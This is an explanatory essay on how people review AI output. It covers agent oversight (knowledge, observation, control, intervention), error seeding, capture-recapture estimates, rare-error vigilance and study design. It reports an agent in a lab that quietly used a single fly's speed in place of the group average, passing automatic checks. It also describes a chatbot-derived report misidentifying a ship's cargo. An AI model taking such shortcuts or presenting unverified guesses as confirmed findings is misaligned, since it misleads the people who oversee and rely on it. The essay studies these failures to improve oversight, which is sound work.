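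Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves accountants' decisions. Huang and colleagues tested how consistently people could classify accounting tasks using their scheme, and whether software could enforce the order of the steps. They say neither test shows better judgment. Accountants could come to answer the questions without thinking. They could also make a wrong first estimate and stick to it. That risk is worth taking seriously because Rosbach's pathologists gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it matched their own mistake.

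The proposed follow-up study would compare four groups of accountants: one without AI, one with AI advice, one with advice and required verification, and one with advice, required verification and a chance to challenge the model. But everyone would record an initial estimate, so the study couldn't show whether that step helps. Testing that would require a group that sees the model's answer without recording an estimate first.

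An independent estimate also takes time, because the reviewer has to do part of the task herself. In the invented firm, it would make sense for a few client reports that depend on judgment, such as whether a customer will pay an overdue debt. It would waste time on extracted invoice fields, because she can check those against the invoice.

### What a reviewer needs to see

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe how a computational biology laboratory checks agents. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give agents such as Claude Code and Codex small research tasks, then examine the results and traces to see whether the agents worked in a way that scientists would accept.

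In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to work out how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so the automatic check would have passed them. The team had to review the agent's steps to find that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

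That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. Suppose three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres per second. An agent that looks only at the second fly reports 10, which is the correct average. If the next video has the same three speeds and the agent picks the first fly, it reports 8, which is too low. A reviewer who checks only the number would approve the first result and have no warning about the second.

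Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its steps and assumptions as well as its output;
- control over its tools, its data and the actions it may take;
- timely intervention, such as pausing it, correcting it or undoing its work.

Intervention depends on the other three, because someone who doesn't know that an agent is calculating an average from only one fly won't know to pause it. Passi and Singh found that developers of the systems they observed mostly offer intervention and some control, perhaps because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what the agent did.

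They then look at three ways to oversee an agent. **Auditing** its work afterwards revealed the fly error, but it takes a lot of reading. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce one short answer about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

Monitoring an agent while it works adds time pressure, so Passi and Singh recommend showing a few informative signs instead of everything. The laboratory's lead researcher had one for a task about how flies walk. A fly's left and right front legs move alternately, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If the lines don't, something is wrong with the data.

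A smaller error may not show up in the same graph. One programming language counts video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by a frame. The lines still alternate and the graph looks fine, so somebody has to compare a few labels with the video frames to find the error. We can learn little from this example about catching errors live, because the team didn't watch the agents continuously and examined their work after the runs.

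**Steering** means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The laboratory's team debated how much of the method to put into the prompt. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, while a detailed one required the scientists to do much of the thinking in advance. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but used more computing.

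Passi and Singh don't report how many errors the laboratory caught or missed, so we can't tell from their cases how well any of the three practices works. The fly example does show that a reviewer sometimes needs to know the agent's method, even if the final number is right. The bookkeeper may not care how the agent got a one-off figure, but she should if she plans to use the same agent every month.

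Links to sources help the reviewer, but they may not identify the exact figure to check. Huang and colleagues looked for 18 figures in 1,406 pages of banks' annual reports. A standard text search ranked the right page first for 13 figures, and among the first three for all 18. But an annual report often prints this year's and last year's figures side by side, so the reviewer still has to find the right row and column. Huang and colleagues therefore include the page, table, row, column, period, currency and unit in their record of each figure.

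### The report about the Chinese ship

Sometimes the most important thing for a reviewer to know is that an AI was involved at all. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

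Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about information on a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and concluded that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

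Commanders treated it like any other report. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely. They found that a chatbot had helped produce the report and had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

Officials found the error by tracing the finished report back to the work behind it, but they did this only at the last moment. The analyst was the first person who could have done it. The second use of AI made the officials' job harder, because the standard format made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence. If the report had included the line "cargo identified by a chatbot, not confirmed against the manifest", every later reader would have known what to check.

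According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one of CNN's sources said the intelligence services had made other such errors. Some senior officials also blamed pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to the sources, the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. CNN's sources described an error that somebody caught, so the case can't show how often such reviews succeed.

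### Who can reject the work

The officials who doubted the report could get the operation called off. A junior accountant who doubts a client report an hour before the deadline may only be able to tell the partner who wants to send it.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name the people who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, demand a new run, inspect its trace or dispute a result before anyone relies on it. They also want review to be part of a person's job, with time and training for it, instead of an extra duty.

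Targets can undermine reviewers' authority to reject changes. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its progress in merged pull requests, so every rejection worked against the goal. The researchers recommend also setting targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer.

A reviewer also needs an option besides accepting or rejecting an output. If she has only those two, she may accept an output because she can't prove it wrong. For each unsupported or disputed claim, the accounting procedure requires her to resolve the problem, accept the claim and give a reason, or withhold a decision.

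### What to record, and what to do after an error

Huang and colleagues give an invented example of withholding a decision. A bank has lent 1,000,000, and there is a 3% chance that the borrower will default, in which case the bank would lose 40% of the loan. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has established whether the forecasts behind the 3% are adequate. The record therefore keeps the 12,000 with a note that it isn't yet a professional conclusion. Without that note, a colleague who finds the number later might use it as one.

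Most outputs don't need such a detailed record. For the invented firm, it would be enough to store these items with each reviewed output:

- the request and the exact version that the reviewer saw, identified by its hash;
- the sources, pages or files that she opened;
- her verdict, with any doubts and how she dealt with them;
- her name, and when she started and finished.

The hash matters because an agent may change a report after the review. The times would show if reviewers had started to spend five minutes on reports that take 20 minutes to check. Huang and colleagues stress that a complete record proves only that somebody followed the steps. For example, their software can check that the accountant gave a reason, but not whether the reason is good.

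When a reviewer finds an error, correcting that one output is rarely enough. Suppose she discovers that the €24,850 in a client report covers only 20 of 47 invoices. The firm could respond in this order:

1. Stop the agent from producing more reports of this kind, and hold those that haven't gone out.
2. Search the stored traces for other runs in which the listing tool returned exactly 20 names. Every one of those totals may be wrong.
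3. Correct the affected reports and tell the clients who received them.
4. Repair the tool, and add an automatic check that counts the files in another way.
5. Record what happened, who found it and which earlier checks missed it.

The second step is possible only if the firm has kept the traces. Passi and Singh advise organisations to secure access to the relevant logs before they adopt an agent, because otherwise they depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong. They would also have organisations report a correct result from a wrong method, like the one from the single fly, as an incident. Reporting it lets a team fix the method before it produces a wrong result.

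### The dispute over human review

Some people hold that a responsible person must review every consequential output. Huang and colleagues build this into their procedure because they think professional judgments and signatures have to stay with people, since an AI system bears no professional liability. They treat this as a principle and leave open whether the review makes the result more accurate.

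The best evidence for this position comes from errors that only an informed person recognised. The automatic check would have accepted the fly result, but the laboratory's scientists rejected it because they knew how such an analysis should work. In the ship case, the existing process had already passed on the false report as ordinary intelligence before people stopped the operation.

Others argue that such reviews often shift the blame without preventing harm. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone", which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A user who clicked "approve" can similarly take the blame for a failure that the developer's design or the employer's deadlines made likely. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's assurance to ChatGPT agent users that "you're always in control" as an example of companies placing responsibility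 on the user.

The studies of approval prompts and medical drafts support this criticism. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that an automatic classifier blocked, and most of the physicians in Biro's study sent at least one faulty reply. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company show how a review can formally continue while reviewers have less time for each item. On this view, it is better to restrict what an agent can reach, make its actions reversible and have programs check the results, because these measures don't depend on a person staying attentive late in the day.

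But these protections also have gaps. Nobody can undo sending a password by email, and an automatic check can accept a number based on a single fly. Passi and Singh say people will always be necessary, but they object to making the user the main safeguard without giving her the means to do the job. They want developers and employers to share the responsibility.

The two positions therefore conflict mainly over outputs that a reviewer could check in theory but lacks the time or evidence to check in practice, and here the critics have the stronger case. An accountant who gets 11 minutes for a 20-minute check is still responsible for the report, but the firm shouldn't rely on her to find its errors. The firm would do better to produce fewer reports or limit what the agent may do. The case for a named person is much stronger when the reviewer has the sources, the time and the authority to refuse,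 especially for irreversible actions.

### What laws and professional rules require

Several laws already address human review that is only a formality. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. According to guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid this rule by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

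The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It will require organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers will have to build the systems so that these people can understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard its output or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Renaming invoices or summarising a supplier contract would not normally fall under these rules.

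Professional rules tend to make the person who signs a document responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law, even if another person or an AI system wrote the draft. The State Bar of California's proposed rule on citations would spell out part of that inquiry.

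Documentation for audits of US public companies must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. It must also let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand the evidence and the conclusions. A signed AI memo without its sources would not meet that standard. Huang and colleagues caution that even their detailed record doesn't by itself establish compliance with any auditing standard.

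None of these rules states how many errors a reviewer has to catch.

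## Measuring whether a review catches errors

A firm can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. An ordinary review record lists only the errors that somebody found, but the person who plants errors knows how many there were to find.

### Planting errors in real work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested a hospital's breast cancer screening by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each case had a made-up name, date of birth and identification number. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers.

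The bookkeeper's firm could do the same with its client reports and extracted invoice fields. Seeded errors are best based on real ones, including some that an earlier review missed, because the errors that reviews catch are mostly easy ones. Evans and colleagues planted some cancers from mammograms that a radiologist had judged normal one or two years before the patient's diagnosis.

Planting the cause of an error is often better than editing the finished report. Suppose an agent reports a total of €61,300 from 47 invoices. If the tester changes the total to €24,850, the trace still shows 47 invoices, and the mismatch gives the reviewer a clue she wouldn't normally have. If the tester instead gives the agent a listing tool that returns only 20 of the 47 names, the agent produces the wrong total itself, and its trace matches its report.

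Outputs seeded with errors should arrive in the same format and at the same times as other work. Someone who doesn't review should plant the errors and keep the list of them where reviewers can't open it. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when.

The firm also has to remove the planted errors. Evans and colleagues blocked the planted cases from official reports, and told a radiologist about a case only if she tried to enter an abnormal result. The firm can store the correct version of each output beforehand and restore it after the review, whether or not the reviewer caught the error. The number of errors removed must equal the number planted, and a search for the wrong versions should find no copies in shared folders. A reviewer's wrong answer should not cause real harm. Anthropic's test of permission prompts prevented this by changing only the displayed text.

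The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. A reviewer who writes "please check the figures" hasn't caught a missing invoice. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, includes locating an error as part of the task.

An LLM judge that scores reviews may give credit too generously. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 47 documents with seeded defects, checked for this by mixing descriptions of six sham defects with those of the real ones for each document. The judges had to decide which of these defects the review had reported. A judge that often credits reviews with finding sham defects is too lenient.

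### What 34 out of 50 means

Suppose the firm's reviewers catch 34 of 50 seeded errors, a detection rate of 68%. The 95% interval runs from about 54% to 79%. If the reviewers catch 40 out of 50 after a training course, the firm can't conclude that the course helped, because chance could easily produce a difference of six. Even with 200 seeded errors, a 68% detection rate would only narrow the interval to between 61% and 74%.

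The mix of errors can matter even more than their number. Suppose 30 of the 50 were wrong amounts, of which reviewers caught 27 (90%), and 20 were missing invoices, of which they caught 7 (35%). If four out of five real errors are missing invoices, the reviewers would catch only about 46% of real errors, although they caught 68% in the test. A firm should therefore report a separate detection rate for each type of error.

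Seeded errors also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 17 real errors during the same period, and their detection rate for real errors was also 68%, there were about 17 / 0.68 = 25 in total, so they missed about eight. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, they could have missed anywhere from about 5 to 14.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

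Two reviewers who check the same work separately can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Suppose one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 15 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 15 = 29 different errors.

The first reviewer found 15 of the second reviewer's 20 errors, or 75%. If she found the same share of all errors, her 24 are 75% of the total, so there are 32:

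total = 24 × 20 / 15 = 32

About three errors therefore remain. Software testers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of bugs in a program, as *Crowdtesting* (2018) explains.

The firm has to record which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts the method needs: errors only the first reviewer found (here 9), errors only the second found (5), and errors both found (15).

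With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If only 13 errors had overlapped, the estimate would have been 24 × 20 / 13, or about 37. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, which is more than most firms would assign to one document.

The method also assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first reviewer found as one the first reviewer missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose there are actually 40 errors, and eight of them concern invoices missing from the agent's file list. If both reviewers work from that list, neither can find those eight. They still find 24 and 20 errors, with 15 in common, and estimate a total of 32. They therefore believe three errors remain, when 11 do.

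The estimate can be too low even if every error is visible. Suppose 20 errors are easy, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding them, while another 20 are hard, with a 30% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 24 errors and 18 are the same, so the estimate is 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 instead of 40. The reviewers agree often because both find the easy errors, and this makes them look more thorough than they are. (If they divide the work between them, they will have too few errors in common, and the estimate will be too high.)

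It therefore helps to give the two reviewers different evidence. One could start from the agent's report and the other from the invoice folder. Neither should see the other's notes until both have finished.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can make detection worse. If each of three reviewers has an independent 40% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 35% of the time. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this pattern in students who sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven people missed more. A firm should therefore investigate an error even if only one reviewer reports it.

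### Which measures to report together

Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors. One reviewer clicks "approve" every time, while another checks each output. Each reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, and each false rejection costs another $10 to clear up.

| | Approves everything | Checks each output |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 95.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 94.7% |
| Detection rate | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
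| False rejection rate | 0 of 980 | 39 of 980 |
| Time per item | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Cost per error caught | No errors caught | $242 |

As in the CSIRO experiment, overall accuracy is misleading because most of the outputs are correct. The reviewer who does nothing scores higher than the other reviewer. The acceptance rates don't show how many errors either reviewer caught. Only the detection rate shows that the reviewer who does nothing catches no errors. The next two rows show the drawbacks of the other review.

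A review looks much cheaper than it is when the test contains far more errors than real work does. If the careful reviewer checks 100 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and her detection and false rejection rates stay the same, each error she catches costs about $9 instead of $242. The cost per error is therefore meaningful only when calculated at the error rate of real work.

Time per item is misleading on its own because reviewers are quickest when they don't check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting the time a tool saves together with the additional errors it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes for each additional error. It is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

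Reviewers should also rate their confidence in each verdict, so that the firm can check whether low confidence is a sign that the output is wrong. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, it no longer was when people used the new interface.

A caught error still has to be corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, treats detection and correction as separate steps. In its standard case, AI flags 80% of the errors of the types it can detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of those flagged. This fixes 64% of the errors of those types and none of the others.

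### METR's trial and reviewers' own impressions

People can misjudge their own performance, as METR found in a trial from February to June 2025 that measured speed rather than error detection. Fortune reports that the 16 experienced software developers who took part expected AI to make them faster. They worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They felt faster with AI but took 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%). On average, they overestimated the benefit to their speed by about 40 percentage points.

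That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began another trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early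 2026 than a year earlier, but doesn't know by how much.

The participants' expectations may help identify tasks suited to AI, even if they are a poor measure of the time saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted AI would make much shorter.

In a METR survey published in May 2026, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR suspects these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

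Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks from a 2025 trial and found that AI slowed developers by 19% or 24%, depending on how he averaged the times. Each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A firm that compares two review methods can likewise measure which one catches more errors on average, but not which would have been better for a particular report.

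Reviewers' impressions of how many errors they catch are probably no more reliable. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw only explanations caught far fewer wrong answers than the other groups but were about as confident. A simple test is to ask reviewers, before telling them the result, what share of the seeded errors they think they caught.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

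Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among specialists. Nine months after the hospital test, six of the radiologists looked at the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic, where only about 1% of the cases had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed they were examining real patients, and this evidently didn't keep them from missing rare cancers.

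*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there", but the analysis found no reliable loss in their ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies reported larger shifts toward "nothing there", so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift.

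Feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift. Caruso and colleagues suggest that, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. A firm could make its invoice reviewers less vigilant by telling them, after each correct invoice, that they were right to accept it.

Regularly seeding errors can partly counteract this. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding extra targets with feedback raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

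But the benefit depended on which targets the researchers added. When all the additional targets were Ts, participants got better at finding Ts but not Os. If a firm seeds only wrong amounts, its reviewers may similarly get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that an invoice is missing.

Other attempts to improve detection have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments that tried measures such as making people answer more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen every case.

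In a study by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a crowdsourcing app sorted images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. They also sorted feedback images, mixed in with the rest, and saw the right answer after each one. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

All of these experiments used images, which is different from reading a contract or a trace. There is less evidence from reviews of AI output. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, though not necessarily because the commands were rare. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing agents, found that participants caught hidden defects more often right after a visible failure. This effect shrank if the agent completed even one task correctly between the failure and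 the defect.

Lijo tested AI reviewers on short briefs with nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true error rate. He used one model and gave it explicit costs, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

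Checking less can be sensible if errors are rare. In Lijo's example, a missed error loses a firm 600 minutes, a caught one takes 10 minutes to repair, and checking a draft takes an average of 5 minutes. Checking then stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. But the firm would need to check 352 drafts without finding a single error to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is that low. A run of 20 correct drafts is therefore very little evidence that a reviewer can check less carefully.

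A test of how vigilant reviewers are in everyday work must keep errors rare. Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 outputs a week, of which 2% are wrong. Adding five seeded errors a week raises the error rate only to about 2.5%, but the firm needs ten weeks to accumulate 50 seeded errors.

### What different kinds of study can show

| Study | What it can show about everyday work | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
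| Laboratory task with planted errors | Errors that people miss even when asked to look, and what makes them miss more | The detection rate in a busy office where errors are rare |
| Small interface study | Where people look and what confuses them | Whether a modest difference between two displays is real |
| Usage logs | How often and how quickly people approve outputs | Whether they were right, or would have done better with another method |
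| Interviews | Why people skip a check or trust an answer | How often they do so, or how many errors they miss |
| Seeded errors in real work | The detection rate for those errors in that workplace | The rate for errors that nobody thought to plant |

Laboratory tasks are best for identifying causes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score that was labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The labels were assigned at random, so any difference in how far the experts corrected the score must come from the label or from chance. One of the researchers told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

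Such tests can show that a plausible safeguard doesn't help. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had to assess a case independently were no better at overseeing a malfunctioning AI system than those who didn't. The procedure that Huang and colleagues propose for accountants also relies on independent assessment. The physicians' experiment was simplified, and its researchers want to repeat it with more patient information and competing tasks.

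Many participants in laboratory tasks face no consequences for their mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used a simulated medical task, notes that its non-expert participants may not have weighed missed illnesses and false alarms as physicians would. Rewards can change what people find. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

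Detection rates in laboratory studies are probably lower than in everyday work because participants have no stake in the outcome, but frequent errors and an explicit request to look for them push the rates up. We don't know how large each effect is, so we can't simply adjust a laboratory result to estimate how often people catch errors in everyday work.

**Small interface studies** often include too few errors to compare displays reliably. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had only 24 judgments of wrong outputs for each display, and its detection rate was 54%. A study would need about 375 such judgments per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 64%.

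A study that finds no significant difference between two methods hasn't shown that they work equally well. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* avoided this mistake by using an equivalence test, with a gap of less than 15 percentage points defined in advance as practically equivalent. But with 50 seeded errors per method and detection rates near 68%, the confidence interval extends about 18 points either side of the measured difference, which is too wide to rule out a gap of 15.

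Usage logs cover real work with real stakes, but they don't contain the right answers. Epoch AI estimated the effort behind software engineers' work with AI, but says it had not measured how long the engineers would have taken without AI and relied on noisy estimates from LLM judges.

Conclusions drawn from the volume of code depend on assumptions about its quality. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided each line was as good and as concise as earlier code (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

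Records of past failures are biased toward errors that checks missed. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system, most incidents occurred while all 4,286 automated tests were passing, and a person using the product found more of them than any other detector did. But the study collected failures that the tests had missed, so it can't show how many others the tests caught.

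**Interviews** can explain behaviour that measurements alone cannot. METR learned from its developers that they were holding back tasks, which it could not have known from the recorded times alone. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* thought that all three tasks had gone well, but had failed one. The participant then suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. The interview also showed that taking part in the study had made this person more careful than a user at work might be.

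### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these measures depend on knowing which outputs are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, but the tester's list of errors misses five of them and includes ten correct outputs. Only 15 of the 25 outputs on the list are then real errors. A reviewer who made no mistakes would reject those 15 and accept the other ten, so her measured detection rate would be only 60%.

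This problem is worst when the people who write the reference answers lack evidence that the reviewers also lack. Gurram's labellers, for example, had not seen the tool outputs. Evans and colleagues had better evidence than the radiologists they tested. They used later biopsies to confirm the cancers, and at least two years without signs of cancer to confirm the normal cases.

A firm can rarely wait two years, but it can have someone with full access to the sources examine every disagreement between the reviewer and the reference answer. That person shouldn't know which verdict is the reviewer's. They should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because the reviewer and whoever wrote the reference answer may have missed the same error.
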